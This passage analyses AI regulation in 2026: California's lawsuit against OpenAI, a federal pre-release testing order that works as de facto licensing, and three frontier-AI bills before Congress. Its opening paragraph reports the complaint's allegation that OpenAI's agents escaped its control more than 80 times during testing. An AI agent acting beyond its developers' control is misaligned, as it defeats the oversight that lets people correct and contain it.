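The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has not yet answered these claims in court. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had been open about the incidents and had strengthened its safeguards.

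The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted only the 80 incidents, but it could reach billions if the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could impose specific safeguards, which SB 53 doesn't do.

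A company that reads the complaint might decide to publish fewer assurances. But a developer that had promised nothing could still face the same nuisance claim, because that claim concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish something on all ten subjects, though they can choose vaguer words.

### A voluntary test that companies may not be free to refuse

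In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to earlier government testing, so for them the order extended an existing practice.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

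A developer may agree to a government test that no rule requires because refusing could cost it more. Suppose it expects a new model to earn $50 million a day. If refusing the test carried a one-in-ten chance of a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's, refusing would cost $95 million on average. The developer would agree to almost any test that cost less.

The arrangement may have made companies more careful, but outsiders have little way to find out. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. SB 53 lets anyone read what a developer has promised, though the penalty for breaking the promise is small. The government can impose severe consequences under the June order, but the public can't see what a model has to do to avoid them, so officials could change the standard from one model to the next without outsiders knowing.

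### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The power to block a model departs furthest from the pledges. At Seoul, each company decided which risks were intolerable, and SB 53 left that decision with the company. Under these proposals, a government official could find a risk intolerable even if the developer's framework allowed it.

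The proposals differ in how much else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how willing the regulator was to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the informal system of June 2026 into an explicit one, which Congress could oversee.
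- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to writing into law the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors in late 2026. Under the draft, a company could no longer end such access after an unwelcome report. Its liability provision also avoids the problem with SB 53, since a company would pay for harm its model caused regardless of what the company had promised in its framework.

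Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong bill, but it would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in March 2027, developers could still end most of their voluntary arrangements until September 2028.
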